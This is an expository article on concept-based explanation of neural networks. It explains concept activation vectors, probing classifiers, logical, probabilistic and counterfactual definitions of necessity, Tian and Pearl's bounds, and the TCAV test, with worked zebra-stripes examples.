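# Testing whether a hidden-layer concept is necessary for a neural network's target class

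## Concepts, hidden layers and the question being tested

Concept-based explanation methods relate a neural network's predictions to properties that people can name, such as the stripes on an animal, a caption printed in a photograph or the sex of a patient. The network computes with pixel values and long lists of intermediate numbers, few of which mean anything to a person. Many other explanation methods describe predictions in terms of these numbers. A saliency map, for instance, weights each pixel of one picture by how strongly the output responds to it, and the viewer must guess what the bright patches have in common. In a concept-based method, the analyst names a property first and then measures how it relates to the network's computation. An analyst may want to know whether the network needs the concept to predict a given class, for example whether a zebra classifier needs stripes to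 output "zebra".

The question is most urgent for people who check a model before a clinic relies on it. A network can reach high accuracy by a shortcut, meaning a feature that accompanies the right answer in the training data but has no real bearing on it. Winkler and colleagues (2019), in *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, tested a melanoma network with European approval as a medical device and found that surgical ink on the skin cut its specificity (the share of harmless lesions it correctly passes) from 84.1% to 45.8%. Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026) cite this result in *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*. In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) trained a network to identify binge drinkers from brain scans with 60.0% accuracy, which fell to 53.3% after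 they retrained it on a sample in which sex no longer correlated with drinking. Guessing would give 50%.

### Encoder, hidden layer and head

A network that sorts photographs of animals, for example, receives each photograph as a vector x of pixel values and passes it through a sequence of layers, each of which computes new numbers from the previous layer's output. The layers between input and output are the hidden layers. The analyst picks one of them and splits the network there. The encoder, f, is everything up to and including that layer, and the head is everything after it. For each photograph, the encoder produces an activation z = f(x), a vector of m numbers. In image networks, a hidden layer's output is often a grid with several channels at every position, which the analyst flattens into one vector. A 14 by 14 grid with 512 channels gives m = 100,352.

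The head turns z into one number per class, the logit. The class with the largest logit is the prediction, and a standard formula, the softmax, converts the logits into probabilities without changing their order. The target class is the output category whose prediction the analyst wants to explain, here "zebra". For that class the whole network comes down to

zebra logit = h(f(x)),

where h is the head's computation for zebra. As long as no connection skips past the chosen layer, the head receives nothing of the photograph except z. If z held no trace of the stripes, then, no head could respond to them.

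### From a named concept to a vector

Analysts usually specify a concept by example. For stripes, they gather a positive set of pictures of striped things and a negative set, often random photographs. The pictures need not come from the network's training data or carry its class labels. In *Cause and Effect*, Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili (2021) describe a network that guesses people's occupations from photographs, where pictures of stethoscopes can define the concept while different pictures, of physicians, represent the class. The sets can also be small. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, which introduced concept activation vectors, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) collected 30 pictures per concept from a search engine. For the class "dumbbell", "arms" came out as more important than the other concepts they tried.

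A text description can replace the pictures, so the analyst does not have to collect them. *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (Lee, Lanza and Wermter, 2023) describes how to do this with CLIP, a model that maps images and texts into the same vector space. CLIP turns the word "stripes" into a vector, and the cosine of the angle between that vector and a picture's vector measures how strongly the concept is present. This works directly only if the activations already lie in CLIP's space. For any other network, someone has to build a map between its activation space and CLIP's.

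With examples in hand, the basic concept vector takes little work. The analyst runs both sets through the encoder and trains a linear classifier on the resulting activations. Training finds weights w and an offset b such that w·z + b is positive for as many of the striped activations as possible and negative for the others. The points where w·z + b = 0 form a hyperplane, the many-dimensional counterpart of a straight line between two clouds of dots on paper. The vector w stands at right angles to that boundary, and scaling it to length one gives the concept activation vector (CAV):

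v = w / ‖w‖.

The concept activation vector for stripes is the direction that leads most directly across a linear classifier's boundary, from the side without stripes to the side with them. The classifier's accuracy on new pictures shows whether the layer's activations distinguish pictures with stripes from pictures without them. Kim and colleagues found that classifiers separated colours well at every layer, while their accuracy for more abstract concepts, such as objects, rose towards the output.

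Faults in the examples used to build a CAV affect the direction of the vector. If every striped picture shows an animal on grass and the negatives are indoor scenes, the vector points partly towards grass. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026), a review of the method's use on tissue images, describes two weak points. The method depends on the quality, quantity and diversity of the examples, and it assumes that a flat boundary can separate the concept.

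Even with good examples, the normal to the boundary can point the wrong way. Suppose one hidden unit carries stripes plus some noise, and a second unit carries only the same noise. The best classifier subtracts the second unit from the first to cancel the noise, so w is proportional to (1, −1), although adding stripes to a picture moves the activation along (1, 0). Pahde and colleagues pointed out this sensitivity to noise and proposed an alternative, the pattern CAV. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes both. For a concept that is either present or absent, the pattern CAV amounts to the mean activation with the concept minus the mean activation without it. In the two-unit example this difference is (1, 0), which matches the effect of adding stripes.

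None of this alters the network. An engineer can instead build a concept bottleneck model (CBM), which predicts named concepts first and then predicts the class from those concepts. Each concept has its own unit, so nobody has to search for a direction. However, training a CBM requires concept labels, and anyone who already has a working model would have to replace it. An auditor has a further reason to prefer analyzing the existing model, because the shortcuts that matter are those of the model in use, and a CBM trained in its place may have different ones.

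### Decodable, used, necessary

Three claims about stripes and the zebra network are easy to confuse. Stripes are decodable if a classifier can detect them from the activations. The head uses stripes if changing only that information in the activation changes the zebra logit. Stripes are necessary, in the everyday sense, if a photograph that the network labels "zebra" would lose that label without them.

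A toy head shows how the answers come apart. Let s, b and g be 1 or 0 according to whether the activation registers stripes, a horse-like body and grass, and let

zebra logit = 2s + 6b + 0g,

with the logit of the best rival class fixed at 5. A photograph with all three features scores 8, and the prediction is zebra. A classifier could decode any of the three. Take away the grass and the logit stays at 8, so grass is decodable and unused. Take away the stripes and it drops to 6, which still beats 5: the head uses stripes, but this prediction does not need them. Only without the body, at 2, does the label go. If the rival's logit were 7, the stripes would become necessary as well, although the head's weight on them is the same as before. Necessity depends on the competition as well as on the concept, and a claim about the whole class has to summarise many inputs on which the answer may differ.

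Real networks can carry information that is useless for the task they were trained on. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, studied networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They cut the training data down to 69,652 sentence pairs in which every main verb was in the past tense, so that tense could not help with the task, and trained comparison networks on an equally large sample of mixed tenses. They then trained probes, small classifiers that take a network's activations as input, to tell past from present. For the simplest network, the probe was right 82.2% of the time when the network had been trained only on the past tense and 82.4% when it had been trained on mixed tenses, against 50% for guessing. The widest gap across four network types was two percentage points. Much of the tense information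 came from pretrained word vectors. When the networks started from random vectors instead, probe accuracy for one of them fell from 82.5% to 61.4%, still above chance. The experiment did not intervene on the head, so it does not directly measure whether the networks used tense, but it shows that a high probe score is not enough to infer that a concept plays a role in the task.

Researchers have often drawn that inference anyway. Belinkov's review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) records that some took good probe performance as a sign of how the original model works, and thought linear probes in particular would identify the features the model uses. Recent work is more cautious. *What do your logits know?* (2026) treats the difference between available information and causal use as well established. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of networks, Barez,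 Wu and colleagues (2026) note that an activation can contain "leftover" information from earlier processing that no later layer uses.

Researchers disagree more about whether a failed probe shows that a concept is irrelevant. Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili think it can, given the right classifier. They copy the head and its weights, change the output to a yes-or-no answer about the concept, and train only the copy, with the encoder frozen. They argue that if a classifier with this architecture cannot detect the concept, the concept cannot have influenced the class. Barez and colleagues, by contrast, list inferring "not encoded" from low probe accuracy among the inappropriate uses of probing. Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili's argument holds if no classifier with the head's architecture could detect the concept. But training on a modest set of examples can miss a solution that exists, so a failed classifier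 is evidence that the concept is absent but does not prove it.

Removing the concept is a direct way to test whether the class depends on it, and it works well where the input is easy to edit. Kim and colleagues trained networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written into each image, and varied how reliably the caption named the right class. They then tested the networks on pictures without captions. Accuracy on cabs stayed high, so those networks did not need the caption to recognize cabs. Accuracy on cucumbers rose as the training captions became less reliable. Removal inside the hidden layer is harder to interpret. Barez and colleagues warn that the output may stay the same because a redundant copy of the information survives. In that case, the class may still need the concept, and the test has shown only that it does not need the removed copy.

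### Four choices behind every test

Testing necessity requires choosing how to represent the concept, how to define necessity, which inputs to use, and what to compare the score with.

A concept may be represented by a linear vector, a difference of means, a trained copy of the head or a text embedding, and the test result can depend on which is used. A test along a single direction cannot detect a concept such as stripes if the layer encodes it in a more complex way.

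Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili illustrate their definition of necessity with a medical example. Fever is necessary for predicting flu if every patient the network classifies as having flu has a fever. This definition considers only actual cases. An auditor might instead want to know whether a patient's flu prediction would disappear if the fever did. Suppose the head responds only to coughing, and every coughing patient in the data also has a fever. Fever then meets the definition, even though removing it would not change any flu prediction.

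The auditing dataset is the set of inputs on which an analyst computes an explanation, and it may differ from the training data. An experiment by Rane and colleagues shows that changing this dataset can change the explanation even when the network stays the same. They trained a skin-cancer network on images with no visible microscope lens, then pasted the lens into a growing share of the melanoma images in the auditing dataset, raising the correlation between lens and melanoma from 0.30 to 0.94. The lens's share of the linear probe's total score across 18 concepts and classes rose to as much as 12% in the last two layers, while scores based on CAVs stayed high and drifted erratically. By their own measure, the lens was present in the early layers but absent by the fourth layer before the output. They take its true importance in the last two layers to be zero because the training images did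 not contain it. This is an assumption, since an unfamiliar object can still shift a logit, but such a shift would not explain why the probe's score changes with the make-up of the auditing dataset.

A score also needs a baseline, because even a random set of pictures yields a CAV. Kim and colleagues therefore refit the vector many times, typically 500, with fresh random negatives, and discard concepts whose results are not consistent. For probes, the usual baseline is a control task, in which the analyst assigns labels at random and subtracts the accuracy on the random labels from the accuracy on the real ones. Rahman and colleagues used whole classifiers as the baseline. They trained 16 to detect one known skin structure each, and another 18 on shuffled melanoma labels. A CAV-based test identified the right structure in 11 of the 16, and a test that edits the images did so in all 16. But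 the classifiers trained on shuffled labels also produced statistically significant responses to the edited images, so a score that merely differs from zero is weak evidence that a classifier depends on the concept.

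## What it means for a concept to be necessary

Suppose a network labels an image "zebra" if and only if it detects stripes or a mane. Whether stripes are necessary for that label depends on the definition of necessity and, under most definitions, on the images in the auditing dataset. Two datasets of 1,000 images each illustrate this. In dataset 1, 100 images show both stripes and a mane, and 900 show neither. In dataset 2, 50 images show only stripes, 50 show only a mane, and 900 show neither. The network labels 100 images "zebra" in each dataset. Assume that it detects both features perfectly and that the auditor's concept labels are correct, so any disagreement between the measures comes from their definitions. In the formulas, c stands for "the image has stripes" and y for "the network predicts zebra".

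### Implication and its graded form

The earlier example of fever and flu uses the simplest definition of necessity, which Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili write as T ⇒ C, where T is the set of inputs that the network assigns to the target class and C is the set of inputs that have the concept. Sufficiency is the reverse, C ⇒ T. In dataset 1, the network never predicts zebra for an image without stripes, so stripes are necessary. It predicts zebra for every striped image, so stripes are also sufficient. In dataset 2, stripes are still sufficient but no longer necessary, because the network also predicts zebra for the 50 images with only a mane.

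A single exception makes a strict implication false, even if it is one image among a hundred thousand. Co-occurrence necessity is a graded form that measures how nearly the implication holds. It is P(c | y), the share of zebra predictions that are made on striped images, and it equals 1 in dataset 1 and 0.5 in dataset 2. The corresponding measure of sufficiency is P(y | c), the share of striped images that get the zebra label, which equals 1 in both datasets.

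Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili read A ⇒ B causally, as meaning that A is the reason for B. This reading does not suit their definition of necessity, T ⇒ C, because it would make the zebra prediction the reason for the stripes. In logic, T ⇒ C means only that C is present whenever T is. If stripes are necessary for the label, then the label is sufficient for stripes in the sense that anyone who sees the label can infer the stripes. The label does not cause the stripes, and writing "zebra" under a photograph of a horse would not add them. In *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency*, Watson, Gultchin and colleagues (2021) point out that a cause can be necessary for an outcome without that outcome being a sufficient cause of it in turn.

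### Conversion and inversion

A second way to grade the implication uses its contrapositive. In logic, "every zebra prediction comes with stripes" is equivalent to "no image without stripes gets a zebra prediction". Relative to the sufficiency claim "if stripes, then zebra", the first statement is the converse, which swaps the two halves, and the second is the inverse, which negates both. Watson and colleagues note that probability has no rule of contraposition, so the two measures can differ once the implication has exceptions. The converse is measured by P(c | y) and the inverse by P(not y | not c), the share of unstriped images that do not get the label. In dataset 2, the converse is 0.5, but the inverse is 900/950, or about 0.95.

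Much of that difference comes from the 900 images that show neither feature. Adding 9,000 photographs of furniture to dataset 2 changes nothing about zebras, but the inverse measure rises to 9,900/9,950, or about 0.995, while co-occurrence necessity stays at 0.5.

Watson and colleagues choose conversion. They compare their two measures to the recall and precision of an imaginary classifier that guesses the network's prediction from whether the concept is present. Necessity, P(c | y), corresponds to recall, the share of zebra predictions that the classifier catches. Sufficiency, P(y | c), corresponds to precision, the share of its zebra guesses that are right. Their main argument is that conversion can express more, because applying the two measures to negated terms also gives the inverse forms. For example, P(not y | not c) is the sufficiency of missing stripes for a label other than zebra.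 A scheme that defines necessity by inversion gets only two of these four quantities. The furniture example gives auditors a more practical reason to prefer conversion, because a necessity score defined by inversion rises with the number of irrelevant pictures.

Neither version distinguishes a concept that affects the network's prediction from one that merely accompanies it. A second network, which predicts "zebra" from the mane alone, gives that label to the same 100 images in dataset 1 as the first network, so P(c | y) and P(not y | not c) both equal 1 even though stripes have no effect on its predictions. Since the two networks agree on every image in dataset 1, no statistic computed from their labels for these images can distinguish them.

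### Removing the concept

The computer scientist Judea Pearl proposed a definition of necessity in 1999 that concerns what would happen without the cause. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, a paper first published in 2000, define the probability of necessity, here called counterfactual necessity, as

PN = P(not y if c were absent | c, y).

The condition on the right selects the images that have stripes and received the zebra label. PN is the share of these images that would lose the label if the stripes were gone and the rest of the image stayed the same.

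In dataset 1, all 100 zebra images have both stripes and a mane. The mane still triggers the label when the stripes are removed, so PN is 0. In dataset 2, the 50 striped images have no other feature that triggers the label, so PN is 1. The other 50 zebra predictions are excluded because those images have no stripes to remove. Co-occurrence necessity (1 in dataset 1, 0.5 in dataset 2) and counterfactual necessity (0 in dataset 1, 1 in dataset 2) therefore rank the datasets in opposite orders for the same network and concept.

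The probability of sufficiency, the counterpart to PN, is P(y if c were present | not c, not y). Among images with neither stripes nor the zebra label, it is the share that would gain the label if stripes were added. In both datasets, it equals 1 for the stripes-or-mane network and 0 for the mane-only network. On dataset 1, the two networks give identical labels and stripes have a PN of 0 in both, but adding stripes to an image with neither stripes nor a mane would show the difference between them.

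Researchers disagree about whether the non-causal measures should be called necessity. In *Explaining Black-Box Algorithms Using Probabilistic Contrastive Counterfactuals*, Galhotra, Pradhan and Salimi (2021) argue that explanations based on correlation between inputs and outputs can mislead, and they base their necessity score on Pearl's definition. Watson and colleagues object that this rules out many ordinary uses of the word, and they offer a framework that covers the logical, probabilistic and causal senses together. The choice of word matters less than the question being asked. P(c | y) is the right measure for guessing from the label whether a picture has stripes, but it is not a reliable test of whether the network needs stripes, because it gives the mane-only network a perfect score.

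The causal definition doesn't specify what else changes when the concept is removed. Galhotra and colleagues let the effects of a change spread through other attributes. They cite a Wall Street Journal investigation of an online shop whose prices depended on how close the customer lived to a competitor's store. Income was not an input, but people far from competitors tended to be poorer, so income influenced the price indirectly. Galhotra and colleagues designed their score to capture this kind of influence. Tests inside a hidden layer usually measure something narrower. Suppose a network reads brain scans. If the patient had been of the other sex, a great many features of the scan would be different, whereas removing information about sex from the activation changes one part of the computation. An auditor has to decide which of these "removed" means before comparing any numbers.

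Papers on concept-based explanation define "necessary" differently. *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (2026) calls a model's concepts necessary when replacing an absent concept's representation with its counterfactual does not change the output. The stripes-or-mane network violates this condition on every image with neither feature, because adding stripes makes it predict zebra. In Pearl's terms, the violation shows that stripes are sufficient on those images, but it does not show whether any prediction needs them.

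### Estimating counterfactual necessity from labels alone

Pearl's definition concerns an outcome that nobody has observed. In medicine this is unavoidable, because the same patient cannot both take a drug and not take it. A network is easier to study because an auditor can run it again on an edited image. But a clean edit may be hard to make, and the auditor may have only a table of concept labels and predictions. Tian and Pearl work out how much an auditor can learn about PN from such a table.

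Without further assumptions, the table for Dataset 1 is compatible with any PN from 0 to 1. A third network that responds only to stripes would label the same 100 images "zebra" and so produce the same table as the first two networks, but its PN for stripes would be 1, whereas theirs is 0.

The usual way forward is to assume exogeneity, also called "no confounding". Let P(y if not c) be the share of all images that would get the zebra label if someone removed the stripes wherever they occur, and let P(y if c) be the share if every image had stripes. The concept is exogenous when

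P(y if c) = P(y | c) and P(y if not c) = P(y | not c).

In words, the way predictions would respond to setting the concept does not depend on whether the image actually has it. The images without stripes can then show what would happen to the striped ones after removal. Randomly adding stripes to half the pictures would secure this. Under exogeneity, Tian and Pearl derive the bounds

max[0, P(y | c) − P(y | not c)] / P(y | c) ≤ PN ≤ min[P(y | c), P(not y | not c)] / P(y | c).

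The bounds are sharp, meaning that no one can narrow them without another assumption.

The assumption they add is monotonicity: giving an image the concept never takes the class away. PN then equals the lower bound,

PN = (P(y | c) − P(y | not c)) / P(y | c).

Epidemiologists call this expression the excess risk ratio and often treat it as the share of cases due to an exposure. Tian and Pearl object that the ratio is purely statistical and has that meaning only if both assumptions hold.

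A second example shows why the monotonicity assumption matters. Suppose stripes are exogenous, and a network predicts "zebra" on 60% of striped images and 40% of unstriped ones. Without assuming monotonicity, we can only bound PN between 1/3 and 1. PN is 1/3 if 40% of images get the label with or without stripes, 40% never get it, and 20% get it only with stripes. PN is 1 if 60% of images get the label only with stripes and the other 40% get it only without them, because every zebra prediction on a striped image then depends on the stripes. The second pattern could occur if adding stripes to pictures of orange animals pushes the prediction towards "tiger". Such competition between classes is plausible enough that auditors should not assume monotonicity by default.

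### Why the formula fails on dataset 1

For the stripes-or-mane network on dataset 1, P(y | c) is 1 and P(y | not c) is 0, so the point formula gives (1 − 0)/1 = 1. The true value is 0, so the formula's error is the largest possible.

The error comes from assuming exogeneity, which fails here. If the stripes were removed from every image in dataset 1, the 100 images with manes would keep their label, so P(y if not c) is 0.1. The table shows P(y | not c) as 0 because the unstriped images in the dataset also lack manes. They are therefore a poor guide to how the network would classify a striped image with its stripes removed. Monotonicity holds, since adding stripes never makes this network stop predicting zebra. Even without that assumption, the bounds give exactly 1, because the lower bound is 1/1 and the upper bound is also 1.

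When exogeneity fails but monotonicity holds, Tian and Pearl's correct formula is

PN = (P(y) − P(y if not c)) / P(c, y),

where P(c, y) is the share of images with both stripes and the label. Dataset 1 gives (0.1 − 0.1)/0.1 = 0. They also write this as the point formula plus a correction, (P(y | not c) − P(y if not c)) / P(c, y), which here equals (0 − 0.1)/0.1 = −1. The division matters. In a dataset ten times as large, with 100 images showing both features and 9,900 showing neither, the gap between the two probabilities shrinks to one percentage point. But P(c, y) shrinks with it, and the correction is still −1. A confounding effect too small to notice in the overall prediction rate can therefore reverse the verdict on a rare class.

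The formula can also underestimate necessity. On dataset 2 it gives 1 − 50/950, or about 0.95, when the true value is 1, because the unstriped images are more likely than the striped ones to have a mane. Tian and Pearl give a starker example with invented figures. In a randomised trial, 16 of 1,000 patients die on a drug and 14 of 1,000 die without it, so the excess risk ratio is only 0.125. Among patients who choose for themselves, 2 of 1,000 users die, against 28 of 1,000 non-users. Together, the two sets of figures imply that every user who died would have survived without the drug, because the terminally ill patients had all avoided it. PN is therefore 1 in this example, which shows that a cause can have a PN of 1 even when its average effect is tiny.

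The drug example relies on bounds that need neither exogeneity nor monotonicity, only the observed table plus the result of an experiment:

max[0, (P(y) − P(y if not c)) / P(c, y)] ≤ PN ≤ min[1, (P(not y if not c) − P(not c, not y)) / P(c, y)].

Both ends of the range are 0 for dataset 1 and 1 for dataset 2. An auditor who knows only the overall rate of zebra predictions after removing stripes, and not which images changed, can therefore get the right answer for both datasets.

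The formula does give the correct value when stripes and manes occur independently. Dataset 3 has 1,000 images, a tenth with stripes and a tenth with manes. If the two are independent, 10 images show both, 90 only stripes, 90 only a mane and 810 neither. Without the stripes, the stripes-or-mane network would lose the label on 90 of the 100 striped images, a fraction of 0.9, and the formula also gives 1 − 90/900 = 0.9.

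| Network and dataset | Converse: P(stripes given zebra) | Inverse: P(not zebra given no stripes) | Point formula | True counterfactual necessity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes or mane, dataset 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Stripes or mane, dataset 2 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1 |
| Stripes or mane, dataset 3 | 0.53 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Mane only, dataset 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Mane only, dataset 2 | 0 | 0.95 | undefined | undefined |
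| Mane only, dataset 3 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |

The inverse measure and the point formula agree in the first four rows because every striped image there gets the zebra label. With P(y | c) equal to 1, the formula reduces to P(not y | not c). The two measures differ in the last row, where the mane-only network ignores stripes but 90% of unstriped images still lack the zebra label because zebra predictions are uncommon. The formula accounts for that and correctly returns 0. On dataset 2, the mane-only network never labels a striped image "zebra", so there is no such prediction to test for dependence on stripes.

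### Attempts to do without the experiment

Target classes are often rare in an auditing dataset, and there is an argument that rarity itself makes necessity likely. Haghighat and Janzing (2026), in *Formalizing and Falsifying Causal Pathways of Rare Events*, prove that for an unconfounded and monotonic cause,

PN ≥ 1 − P(y)^E,

where E is a score that equals 1 if the cause guarantees the outcome and 0 if it leaves the outcome's probability unchanged. The reasoning is that when an outcome is rare, every cause that guarantees it must be rare as well, so a second such cause is unlikely to be present in the same case. In dataset 3, where zebra predictions make up 19% of the total and stripes guarantee one, the bound is 0.81 and the true PN is 0.9. Apply it to dataset 1 regardless of confounding and it gives at least 0.9, against a truth of 0. The second cause is just as rare there, but it turns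 up every time the first one does. Features of the same animal do tend to turn up together, so rarity is little comfort in image classification.

Another approach is to measure the other causes and hold them fixed. Galhotra and Halpern (2024), in *Intervention and Conditioning in Causal Bayesian Networks*, show that PN can then come from observational data alone. In the example, the only other direct cause of the prediction is the mane, and their formula becomes

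PN = Σ P(m | c, y) · P(not y | not c, m),

with the sum running over m = mane and m = no mane. It takes the striped zebra images, splits them by mane, and looks up how often unstriped images of the same kind fail to get the label. In dataset 2 none of the striped images has a mane, and unstriped images without a mane never get the label, so PN is 1. In dataset 3 the sum is 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. Both answers are right.

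The calculation can't be completed on dataset 1. Every striped image has a mane, so the calculation requires the prediction on images with a mane and no stripes, and there are none. Galhotra and Halpern state that each combination of causes used in the formula must occur with positive probability. They also assume that the network's responses to different combinations are independent, which they consider reasonable when all the direct causes are observable. A deterministic network meets this second condition if the list of causes is complete. For a real image network, though, a list of named concepts will hardly ever be complete, and an unlisted concept can occur together with a listed one, as the mane does with stripes.

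Treating the network's input as exogenous does not avoid the problem either. *Regional Explanations via Causal Sufficiency and Necessity* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2026) looks for a region of the input space such that inputs inside it produce a given output and inputs outside it do not. Its measure draws whole inputs from the data on each side of the boundary and multiplies how often the output occurs inside by how often it fails to occur outside. With "has stripes" as the region, dataset 1 gives 1 × 1 = 1 for both the stripes-or-mane network and the mane-only one. Pearl's measure of joint necessity and sufficiency is the share of images that would get the label with stripes and would not get it without them. It is 0.9 for the stripes-or-mane network and 0 for the mane-only one. Chen and colleagues are right that nothing upstream of the whole image confounds its effect on a fixed network.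 But stripes are only one property of the image, and unstriped images in dataset 1 also lack manes. The measure describes where a prediction occurs, as intended, but does not isolate the effect of one concept.

### One image, a class, every possible image

For a single image and a fully specified edit, a deterministic network either keeps the label or loses it, so counterfactual necessity is 0 or 1. Necessity for one individual becomes a probability when part of the situation is unknown. In an example from Galhotra and colleagues, a credit model approved Irrfan's loan application. His credit history has a necessity score of 53%, which is the estimated chance that the model would have refused him if his history had been worse.

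The result for one image may depend on what replaces the concept. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (Amgoud and Cooper, 2026) gives a strict definition, in which a set of an input's feature values is a local necessary reason if changing all of them changes the class, whatever the new values, while the rest of the input stays fixed. If an image loses the zebra label when a plain coat replaces the stripes but keeps it when spots do, the stripes are not a local necessary reason, although a test using only plain coats would suggest they were necessary. On an image from dataset 1, neither the stripes nor the mane is a local necessary reason, but the two together are. Removing concepts one at a time would miss this, so some tests search for minimal sets of concepts.

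A finding of this kind supports a claim about the image tested, and perhaps about little else. Haghighat and Janzing describe an outcome that requires both a cause X and an extremely rare second factor. Wherever the outcome occurred, it would not have occurred without X, but in the vast majority of cases X makes no difference because the second factor is missing. They therefore prefer to explain rare events by the average effect of an intervention. The single case may still be what matters to an auditor who has to explain a specific misdiagnosis.

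Researchers average results over examples to reach a statement about the class. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) does this inside a model that takes both images and text. For each example, the test replaces the part of an intermediate activation that lies along the directions selected for a concept. The necessity rate is the fraction of examples in which this disrupts the model's original answer. One set of tests uses questions whose answer is a capital city, with directions for either the capital itself or its country. The corresponding sufficiency test restores the selected components and checks whether a correct answer returns. Pearl's sufficiency differs because it starts from inputs that never had the concept.

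An average of this kind belongs to a network together with a set of inputs. The stripes-or-mane network scores 0 on dataset 1 and 1 on dataset 2, and neither figure is a fixed property of the network. PN also leaves out the predictions made without the concept, so in dataset 2 a PN of 1 is compatible with half of all zebra predictions occurring on unstriped images. Multiplying the two measures gives a figure that covers the whole class:

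share of zebra predictions lost if stripes vanished = P(c | y) × PN.

The product is 1 × 0 = 0 in dataset 1, 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 in dataset 2, and 90/190, or about 0.47, in dataset 3. An auditor measuring how much of a class depends on a suspected shortcut, in the population the dataset represents, should use this product, because either factor can be high when the product is low.

The strongest claim of necessity covers every combination of values that the features allow. Amgoud and Cooper define a global necessary reason for a class as a non-empty set of feature values without which the classifier never assigns that class. Their example is a classifier that suggests an outing for a friend. It suggests the beach if and only if the weather is hot, so heat is a global necessary reason for the beach. It suggests the mountain when the weather is mild and the friend likes climbing, or when it is freezing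 and the friend likes skiing. These two cases share no feature value, so the mountain has no global necessary reason.

"Zebra" also has no global necessary reason in the stripes-or-mane network, since an image can get the label with just one of the two features. In the mane-only network, the mane is a global necessary reason. The definition separates these two networks, which dataset 1 could not, but only because it covers combinations of features that dataset 1 lacks. Amgoud and Cooper prove that no method restricted to features shared by all members of a class can guarantee a global necessary reason for every class of every classifier.

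If stripes were a global necessary reason for "zebra", co-occurrence necessity would be 1 in any dataset with zebra predictions, and PN would be 1 wherever a striped image got the label. Amgoud and Cooper work with a finite list of features, each with finitely many values, so one can in principle check every combination. An image network's inputs are all possible arrays of pixels, including noise and images deliberately altered to cause misclassification. A single unstriped array labelled "zebra" would refute the claim that stripes are globally necessary, but even a very large dataset of ordinary photographs could not prove it.

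## The gradient test: TCAV

Counterfactual necessity concerns what happens when a concept is removed, which is hard to do cleanly. Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV) avoids the removal by using the slope of the head to measure how a class's logit responds to the concept. It works on a trained network with a few dozen example pictures. Kim and colleagues introduced TCAV and the concept activation vector in the same paper. *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (Feng, Moshkovitz and colleagues, 2024) gives a theorem that TCAV measures necessity under certain conditions. The theorem is correct, but almost no real network meets those conditions, and when they aren't met, the score can be 1 for a concept that isn't necessary for any prediction and 0 for one that is necessary for every prediction.

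### From a slope to a score

The analyst takes the concept vector v for stripes and the activation z = f(x) of one zebra photograph, moves the activation a tiny distance ε along v, and compares the zebra logit before and after. The change per unit of distance, as ε shrinks towards zero, is the directional derivative:

S(x) = lim [h(z + εv) − h(z)] / ε = ∇h(z) · v.

The gradient ∇h(z) gives the rate at which the logit rises with each of the m numbers in the activation, and it takes a single backward pass through the head to compute. If S(x) is positive, moving the activation slightly in the stripes direction raises the zebra logit for this photograph.

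The TCAV score summarises a whole class:

TCAV = (number of class inputs with S(x) > 0) / (number of class inputs).

Only the sign of S(x) counts, so a photograph with a slope of 0.001 adds as much to the score as one with a slope of 10. Kim and colleagues compute the score over inputs labeled with the class. Feng and colleagues use the network's predictions instead of the labels, since the true label has no bearing on how the model works. An auditor testing necessity should do the same, because only an input that the network has assigned to the class can lose that class.

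Kim and colleagues tested TCAV on two widely used image classifiers. They found that red was important for fire engines, stripes for zebras and Siberian huskies for dogsleds. The concept "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron", although neither network had "female" among its classes. The scores also varied by layer. Stripes influenced the zebra score in earlier layers, while a concept of race had a stronger signal for the ping-pong ball class in layers close to the output.

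### The test against 0.5

Even random pictures yield a vector, and therefore a score, so Kim and colleagues run a two-sided t-test on the scores from about 500 refits. Each refit uses the same concept pictures but different random negatives. The null hypothesis is that the scores average 0.5, as expected if the direction is as likely to lower the logit as to raise it. They also halve the significance threshold to correct for testing two hypotheses. In one layer, the test filtered out the concept "dotted" despite its high score for zebras.

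The test statistic is

t = (average score − 0.5) / (standard deviation / √number of runs),

and the analyst chooses the number of runs. Suppose the scores average 0.52 with a standard deviation of 0.10. With 20 runs, t is 0.9, and the concept fails the test. With 500 runs, t is 4.5, and the same concept passes easily. A significant result therefore shows that the average differs from 0.5, but the difference may be tiny. Since the test is two-sided, a concept that consistently lowers the logit passes as well. And because every run uses the same concept pictures, the test cannot detect a fault that those pictures share, such as a grassy background.

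The value 0.5 is not always the right baseline either. In *Concept-Based Explanations to Test for False Causal Relationships*, Nejadgholi, Kiritchenko and colleagues (2023) used TCAV to score "concepts" made of random tweets on three classifiers of abusive language. The scores averaged 0.5 for one classifier and 0.7 for the other two, with a standard deviation of 0.4 for all three. Over 500 runs, a mean of 0.7 with that standard deviation gives t = 11 against the null of 0.5, so random tweets would count as a highly significant concept. Nejadgholi and colleagues avoid this by comparing each real concept directly with the random ones.

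### The caption experiment

Kim and colleagues tested the TCAV score on the four networks they had trained on captioned pictures. They used each network's accuracy on pictures without captions as an approximate ground truth for what it relied on. They built one concept vector from the pictures of each class and another from captioned pictures in which they shuffled every pixel outside the caption. The TCAV score of the image concept closely followed the accuracy. The score was high in all four networks for cabs, and for cucumbers it varied with the reliability of the training captions.

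For comparison, the researchers showed 50 people saliency maps from the same networks and asked them to rate, on ten-point scales, how important the picture and the caption were to the model. The participants were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

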